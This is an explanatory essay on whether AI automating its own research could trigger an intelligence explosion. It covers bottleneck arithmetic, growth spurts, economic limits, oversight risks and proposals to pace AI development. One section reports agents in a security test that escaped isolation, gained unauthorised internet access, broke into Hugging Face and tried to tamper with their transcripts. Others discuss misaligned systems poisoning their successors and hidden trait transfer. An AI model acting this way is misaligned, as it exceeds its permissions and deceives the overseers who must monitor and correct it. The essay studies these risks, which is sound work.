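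Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve made one operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%. The operation must therefore have taken roughly 5% of the original training time, which is the most AlphaEvolve could ever save by speeding it up.

At 1.23 times its former speed, the operation takes 1/1.23, or about 81%, of its former time, a saving of 18.7%. If that saving equals 1% of the whole training run, then

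*p* × 0.187 = 0.01

and *p* is about 5.3%. (If the 23% instead describes the cut in running time, *p* is 4.3%. The 1% is also a rounded figure, so the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.)

A kernel that took no time at all would therefore have shortened training by about 5.3%, or less than five days on a 90-day run. AlphaEvolve has already achieved almost a fifth of that saving. Further speed-ups of 23% would save less each time, with the second saving 0.8% of the original training time and the third 0.7%.

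A program that could only tune this kernel would soon run out of useful improvements to make. AlphaEvolve can work on other parts of the system, and already has. If it found the same 23% speed-up in every operation, training as a whole would be 23% faster. The feedback loop therefore depends more on how many different parts a program can improve than on how well it improves any one of them.

### Growth spurts

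Cunningham and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a loop in which better algorithms produce better AI researchers. Suppose that training requires two processes with efficiencies *A*₁ and *A*₂. Efficiency is the inverse of computing cost, and the costs of the two processes add up, so overall efficiency *A* satisfies

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

AI can improve only *A*₂. For example, suppose a model learns by attempting problems and then adjusting its network based on the results. Attempts use 99 units of computing and adjustments use 1, and AI researchers can reduce only the computing used for attempts. These numbers are invented to illustrate the pattern.

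1. The first halving of the cost of attempts takes six months.
2. When training becomes more efficient overall, research labour grows in proportion, which shortens the time to the next halving.
3. Ideas also become harder to find, so each halving takes about 1.41 times as much work as the one before.

In Jones's terms, λ is 1 and β is 0.5. The table shows some of the first twelve halvings, assuming the improved AI takes over the research after each one.

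| Halving | Months it takes | Months since the start | Overall efficiency | Overall growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2 times | 12% |
| 2nd | 4.3 | 10.3 | 4 times | 17% |
| 4th | 2.3 | 15.6 | 14 times | 31% |
| 6th | 1.4 | 18.8 | 39 times | 41% |
| 8th | 1.2 | 21.2 | 72 times | 23% |
| 10th | 1.6 | 24.1 | 91 times | 5% |
| 12th | 2.8 | 29.1 | 98 times | 0.8% |

Progress more than triples in speed within a year and a half, then nearly stops. By the twelfth halving, attempts are 4,096 times cheaper, but training as a whole is only 98 times cheaper. It can never become more than 100 times cheaper while adjustments still cost 1 unit. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt".

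The spurt ends because the cost of attempts becomes too small a share of the total to matter. At the start, making attempts 1% more efficient raises overall efficiency by 0.99%. After the cost of attempts has halved seven times, the same improvement raises overall efficiency by 0.44%, and the figure keeps falling towards zero. The feedback to the AI researchers weakens at the same rate.

Without the cost of adjustments, the same model would reach infinity after about 20 months. Yet the two versions are hard to tell apart for the first 15 months, since the first four halvings take 15.4 months in one and 15.6 in the other. An outsider who saw only that progress was speeding up could not tell whether it was a spurt or an explosion. With a record of how much each part of training costs and which parts AI is improving, they could tell much earlier.

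A stalled process can also start again. Suppose that after the tenth halving AI researchers learn to improve adjustments as well, and that the first halving for adjustments is as easy as the first was for attempts. Research labour is now 91 times what it was, so this halving takes about two days instead of six months. Experiments would take longer than that in practice, but based on the model, a bottleneck may delay an acceleration and then make it more abrupt.

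Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to give the biggest boost where results are easy to verify, such as making models run faster or getting more out of an existing model. They expect a smaller boost in designing new neural network architectures. A program can time a new kernel thousands of times in a day, while testing an architecture at full size takes a whole training run.

### Low ceilings

A spurt can end sooner if the part that AI improves is already close to the best possible. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a kernel that runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency. If the Gemini operation were also at 50%, AlphaEvolve could save at most half of 5.3%, or less than 3%, of training time. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve much further.

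In the discussion below *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a commenter suggests that the mathematics of computation could also slow self-improvement. Designing circuits and managing memory involve problems related to finding the shortest round trip through many towns. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves all such problems quickly, so even a very intelligent machine might need much more computing for each further gain. The commenter concedes that the cases that arise in practice may be much easier than the worst ones. Another commenter replies that hardware and software have improved quickly so far. Engineers also rarely need a perfect layout, so the difficulty of finding one limits self-improvement less than it first appears to.

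### Better at algorithms, but not at everything else

A loop that keeps accelerating might still not produce the kind of machine Good had in mind. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, and broad capabilities, which matter across the economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into research. An AI system could therefore keep getting better at making AI more efficient while its value to a hospital or a building firm rises slowly.

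Broad capabilities accelerate too if they keep benefiting from greater efficiency as much as before. A shortage of data could reduce that benefit, and even a small reduction could stop the acceleration. With the values from the earlier accelerating case, λ = 0.5 and β = 0.35, efficiency grows about 11% faster after each doubling. If each doubling also makes further efficiency gains 10% less useful for broad capabilities, the two effects cancel and broad capabilities improve at a steady pace. If it makes them 20% less useful, broad capabilities improve more and more slowly while research on algorithms speeds up.

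Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that such a clean division is a strong simplification. The skills that improve algorithms overlap with those for programming and much of mathematics, because results in all three can be checked quickly. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect it to be very uneven. AI might solve old mathematical problems and find new materials through computational chemistry while making slow progress in messier fields. The mathematical results of 2026 fit this description, though they don't show that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun.

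The gains could spread to other tasks if the narrow search happened to find a better way of learning. Today's models usually need many examples, and their connections stay fixed once a company releases them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system that aims only for higher benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps adjusting those connections during use. A model with such an algorithm could learn a trade on the job, as a new employee does, and the shortage of data would matter much less.

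This route is plausible because researchers can measure how many examples a model needs, so a program could search for ways to reduce that number. But the program would keep only methods that improve benchmark scores. If the benchmarks consist of short, self-contained tasks, it might discard a method whose benefits appear only after months in an unfamiliar workplace. Cunningham and colleagues think AI agents might make steady progress on benchmarks but still be poor at making the major breakthroughs that let models learn efficiently in new environments.

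### Essential work that is hard to improve

Economists have long studied what happens when one part of an economy improves much faster than another. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* starts its discussion from an observation William Baumol made in 1967. Sectors with rapid productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower sectors, perhaps including many services, grow as a share. Economists call this "Baumol's cost disease". The growth spurt follows the same pattern, since after the cost of attempts halves ten times, its share of the total cost falls from 99% to 9%.

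Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, conclude that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". On this view, a machine that surpasses everyone at most tasks might still not cause an explosion if the economy also needs tasks the machine cannot do.

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that limit overall progress weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers can invert matrices, a standard calculation, very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He argues that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

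Historical evidence partly supports him. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary draft, find that within individual tasks the productivity of machines and other capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. They think the main benefit of automation comes from moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve rapidly. With a gap of 3 points, the machine's advantage doubles in about 23 years, so the benefits of past automation have come gradually.

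The economy is harder to speed up than AI research. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so by Amdahl's reasoning a country with unlimited free software would be only about 2% richer if nothing else changed. Most of the rest involves things like buildings, vehicles and patients. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be automated before most other work because it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also know their own work better than anyone else's and have a strong commercial reason to automate it.

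### Whether automation can outrun the bottlenecks

The share of research that machines cannot do may shrink over time. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which several research sectors help one another and higher output pays for more research. For instance, better software might help engineers design better chips, which help software researchers. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth as long as machines take over further tasks fast enough.

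Amdahl's law shows why the speed of automation matters. Suppose people still do half of the research, and their share halves every year.

| Year | Share still done by people | Greatest possible gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 times |
| 1 | 25% | 4 times |
| 2 | 12.5% | 8 times |
| 3 | 6.25% | 16 times |
| 4 | 3.1% | 32 times |

The work that hasn't been automated limits the speedup every year, but that limit doubles each time the remaining share halves. If better AI also makes the next task easier to automate, the share could halve faster each time. But if the last 5% of the work can't be automated, the speedup stops at a factor of 20. Research would then make 20 years of progress in one, which would still count as an intelligence explosion in the loose sense but would not lead to growth without limit.

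In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research combined with just 5% automation in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. But the simulation assumes that machines already do all the software research, which people who stress bottlenecks doubt. Chan and colleagues say only that fast automation could "in principle" overcome the bottlenecks, and they note that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would hold research back.

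The two sides therefore disagree more about how long essential tasks will take to automate than about the mathematics. Jones can agree with Davidson and colleagues that growth would explode once almost every weak link was gone, but not if an essential task could not be automated for decades. Companies also choose what to automate, and they gain most by next automating whichever task holds up everything else, which supports the optimists' case. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet included this choice in their model but consider it a promising direction for research.

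AI's share of research spending can be used to estimate how much AI labour currently contributes to research. If companies spend efficiently, a 1% increase in AI labour raises total research effort by 1% times that share. An older study of the trade-off between training models and running them implies that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is equivalent to roughly 15 to 30% more AI labour. If running AI systems as researchers takes up a tenth of the research budget, each point therefore adds only 1.5 to 3% to research effort.

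Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a self-sustaining acceleration needs about 15% per point. Given these figures, companies would have to spend between half and all of their research budgets on running AI. They probably spend far less, though the share has been rising quickly. The result is only a rough guide, because the estimates come from two studies of different tasks and older models.

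### Choosing problems and judging results

Researchers often use "taste" to mean the ability to tell which problems are worth working on, which results to trust and when to give up on an idea. Cunningham and colleagues give AI agents lacking taste as their example of how human labour could become the bottleneck. Even if the agents did everything else, the work would still have to wait for the few people whose judgement the company trusts.

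Results don't wait long for review when a computer can judge them. Karpathy's agent could get through about 700 experiments in two days because it used the model's error rate to choose which changes to keep. If one expert had needed an hour to assess each result, the assessments would have taken more than 17 working weeks.

When a problem is new, it can take months to define what makes one solution better than another. Mathematicians had already done this for the kind of open problems that Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve. The team tried more than 50 and could set up most of them within hours. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about three-quarters of cases and improved on it in a fifth.

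The evidence on whether AI has taste is mixed. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford recruited more than 100 language-technology researchers, who rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with those of human experts. When researchers then carried out some of the ideas, the ratings of the AI's ideas fell more than those of the human ones. Ideas that sound promising to experts can still disappoint, and in this case that became clear only after people had spent many hours on each project. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra had AI systems carry out four research projects autonomously and found weaknesses in both taste and execution.

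More recent models appear to have better judgment. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude and human researchers made decisions about AI research. Claude models released in 2025 beat the people half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time. If this result holds up, people no longer have a clear advantage at choosing the next step in a project. But Anthropic tested its own model, and deciding what to try next in an existing project is easier than deciding which project to start. A poor choice of project can waste a year and take about that long to discover, while a poor next step might waste only a day.

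*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* raises a more basic doubt. It argues that truly new discoveries owe a great deal to luck, and that people may make them partly because they get distracted and stray from the sensible approach. If so, more intelligence would help less than expected. Millions of AI researchers could try far more things than a few thousand people, and so have many more lucky accidents. But someone would still have to notice which accidents were valuable, and in fields where results can't be checked quickly, this takes the same judgement that people now supply.

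Companies could measure how much they still depend on human judgement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest interviewing research staff about where AI falls short, and publishing the share of technical advances that AI produced. A company could also record each time a researcher overrules an AI's choice of experiment, run both experiments in a random sample of those cases, and count how often the researcher was right.

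## Why the speed of the loop matters for catastrophic risk

Once AI systems can judge results as well as produce them, research no longer has to wait for people. The extra speed could help bring about a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over AI, even if no system in use today could cause one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that the pace matters because it "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase".

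### Five years of progress in six months

In the extrapolation by Chan and colleagues, research eventually goes ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks. Suppose a government then spends six months reviewing the safety of a new model. In that time, the company would make about five years' worth of progress at today's pace, which is longer than the time since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The company would have replaced the model long before the review ended.

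This comparison assumes that research stops accelerating when the review begins. If each doubling of efficiency kept taking 76% as long as the last, as in the extrapolation, the equations would predict infinite efficiency less than two months into the review. Training times and physical limits would prevent that, but the figure of five years, which assumes a steady pace, could still be too low.

Laws take longer than reviews. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does today, a law that took as long would arrive after more than 30 years' worth of progress at today's pace.

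### Safety work falls behind

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord argues that automated research would probably speed up AI capabilities more than it would speed up safety research, deliberation within companies or society's ability to respond. Speed would do much less harm if everything sped up equally.

Chan and colleagues give viruses and vaccines as an example. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture, distribute and inject a vaccine. Attack and defence are more evenly matched in computer security, because AI can find a flaw and write the repair at similar speeds, but an organisation may still take weeks to approve and install the repair. The order of discoveries also matters, since a model that can help to design a virus might arrive before reliable safeguards against misuse.

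Faster progress also makes the jump between models bigger. If a company releases a model every six months, each one normally brings six months' worth of progress, but at ten times the pace each would bring five years' worth. Ord points out that society would have no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before it faced very powerful ones. More frequent releases would make the jumps smaller but leave less time to study each model.

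### People lose sight of the research

Researchers often discover faults while doing something else, such as reading a log or working out why an experiment failed. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of this work, they could lose both these chances to find faults and the expertise to recognise and fix them.

The first tasks that agents take over may include some of the most useful for oversight. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates that coding agents succeeded on their own in 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that runs finished models. An agent that watches a training run may catch more faults than a tired engineer, but people then depend on it to report them.

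An incident in July 2026 illustrates how hard such oversight can be. OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work on computer security tests, supposedly in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that agents set up a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to tamper with their own transcripts. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026) reports that the attack was so extensive that independent investigators needed AI to analyse it. These agents were taking a test rather than developing a successor, and people did find out what had happened. But an investigation that takes weeks is a much weaker safeguard if the company trains several new models in the meantime.

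### Faults that pass to successors

AI systems already write code and training exercises for later models. If they also graded the answers and chose which changes to keep, a fault in one system could affect every one of these steps. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system, one with aims its developers did not intend, could "poison" the development of its successors. Ord likewise warns that a single such system could deliberately corrupt all later ones.

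The fault might also spread unintentionally. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a language model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on these lists, and it began to prefer owls too, although the lists did not mention owls. This happened only when both models started from the same model or closely matched ones, but it shows that people can't always find a fault by reading the training data.

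A faster loop produces more generations between checks. Suppose each new generation has a 1% chance of acquiring a serious, unnoticed fault. The chance of at least one such fault in a year is about 4% with four generations a year, and about 41% with one a week. The 1% is an invented figure, and the real chance might be lower if each generation changed less. Good's argument required the first ultraintelligent machine to be docile, but in a long chain of successors, every later machine would have to be docile too.

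### When a lead of months becomes decisive

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that the leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). If two companies follow the same path three months apart, the leader is ahead by three months of progress at today's pace. If progress were ten times faster, the same gap would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and a country's lead of 6 to 12 months would equal 5 to 10 years.

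Chan and colleagues fear that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberwarfare. Rivals who expected this might threaten or attack first, so the prospect could be dangerous even if an intelligence explosion never came. Leaders who want to seize power in their own country now need many officials and soldiers to cooperate, and automating the work of the state would reduce that need.

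Such a lead may not last. If progress levels off, a rival three months behind reaches the same level three months later. The leader gains a lasting advantage only by using the lead in the meantime or by stopping others from catching up.

### Reasons to expect more time

Chan and colleagues present several of the counterarguments themselves. One is that AI could surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics and computer security long before it does so in general, which would give society time to respond. The mathematical results of 2026 make this plausible. But superhuman skill in computer security could itself do great damage, so this sequence would delay only some of the dangers.

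Physical work would also slow things down, since even a brilliant design for a new material still needs experiments, suppliers and permits. This delay is reassuring for factories and weapons that take years to build, but less so for a virus, because the slow physical work then falls mainly to the defenders.

Safety research may speed up too, and AI has already beaten human experts at getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. OpenAI reports that the time its staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. That increase would not keep up with a tenfold rise in pace unless AI also made each week of safety work far more productive. People would also need a way to trust safety results from the same AI systems they are examining, and Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem.

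The spread of capable AI could preserve the balance of power, and better defences could make countries more secure. But wide access also gives more people the means to do harm, so its overall effect depends on whether it helps attackers or defenders more.

### Is an explosion the wrong thing to worry about?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to have large effects, but reject the habit of treating it as a separate species or an autonomous superintelligence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

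Narayanan applied this view to Anthropic's figures in September 2026. He argued that people conflate delegating tasks to AI, automating those tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion, though none of these guarantees the next. More AI-written code has not brought a matching rise in software releases, and he expects the same pattern in research because people will still do the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks. He also worries that researchers using similar models will have similar ideas, so that each researcher produces more while the field as a whole slows down.

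METR later found, tentatively, that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, which weakens part of this argument. People were still in charge of the research there, though, as Narayanan would expect.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith doubts that the explosion is the right thing to discuss. In another post, he wrote that there is a substantial chance that AI-designed viruses, released by people or AI agents, will kill most people within a decade or two. A danger of that kind depends on how skilled AI becomes, not on how quickly it improves. Slower progress would help only if people used the extra time to improve their defences.

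Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, questions what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to and describes the intelligence explosion as one of the promises of the AI boom. Companies raising money have a reason to talk about it, but we can't infer from that whether the acceleration is real.

Narayanan regards the human bottleneck as a safeguard because it keeps people involved at enough points in the research to stay in control. He does not rule out government action, and he considers a fully closed loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

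### What Chan and colleagues want governments to do

Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, although they take the possibility of an explosion much more seriously. The group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The company researchers signed in a personal capacity. The group argues that governments must prepare before an explosion starts, because it would move faster than normal policymaking, and sets three priorities.

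1. **Find out how far automation has gone.** Companies would report the share of research that AI does, the pace of progress, how they divide their spending, and how they oversee AI in important decisions. Auditors could work inside the companies, as inspectors do in American nuclear plants. Existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI that companies use internally or do not specify what to report.
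2. **Be able to slow or redirect the research.** Governments could limit how much capabilities may rise within a given period, require isolated networks for risky experiments, and prepare to pause particular jobs in data centres. Countries could share reports of incidents and develop ways to verify an agreement.
3. **Prepare society for the effects.** This includes emergency plans, better medical defences, and safeguards against governments using AI to escape legal limits.

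The second priority is risky, as they acknowledge, because a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except a favourite. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, are also unsure whether the benefits of slowing down outweigh the costs. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose setting thresholds in advance. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

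### Attempts to set the pace

Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked their government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training after the Hugging Face attack. On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among his supporters, and President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, among his opponents. Later that month, according to InfoCom, Trump told the United Nations that his country would reject any globalist scheme to control AI. OpenAI also wrote in September that it should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely" (quoted by Narayanan).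 On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration, judging by the models it expected and its overall progress rather than by current models (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Mathur reports that in the same month, Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Also in November, OpenAI repeated its call for a law requiring companies to report signs of recursive self-improvement.

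Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, including whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, during which the model may still do safety work.

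A waiting period lengthens the generation time. The table shows how many generations fit into a year if each model must finish training, and then wait, before it works on the next.

| Length of training run | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 3.8 |

A 14-day wait makes little difference while training takes three months, but a large one if AI shortens training to a week. Any fixed minimum wait also rules out singular growth, by Ord's theorem. But a wait does not limit how much better each generation can be, and a company that waits when its rivals do not may lose its lead. The rule would also need a clear definition of a new model, since developers can keep improving an old one with further training and better tools.

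Limiting the pace itself would require an agreed way to measure it. In late November, Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely pieces. OpenAI tested 13 of its models on code that was not in their training data and published the logarithm of each model's perplexity. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

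Perplexity has serious gaps as a measure of intelligence. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies' scores are hard to compare because their models divide text differently. Ord suspects that the sudden change in OpenAI's figures may be an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test data were limited. Perplexity also covers only the first stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, scored almost the same because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress.
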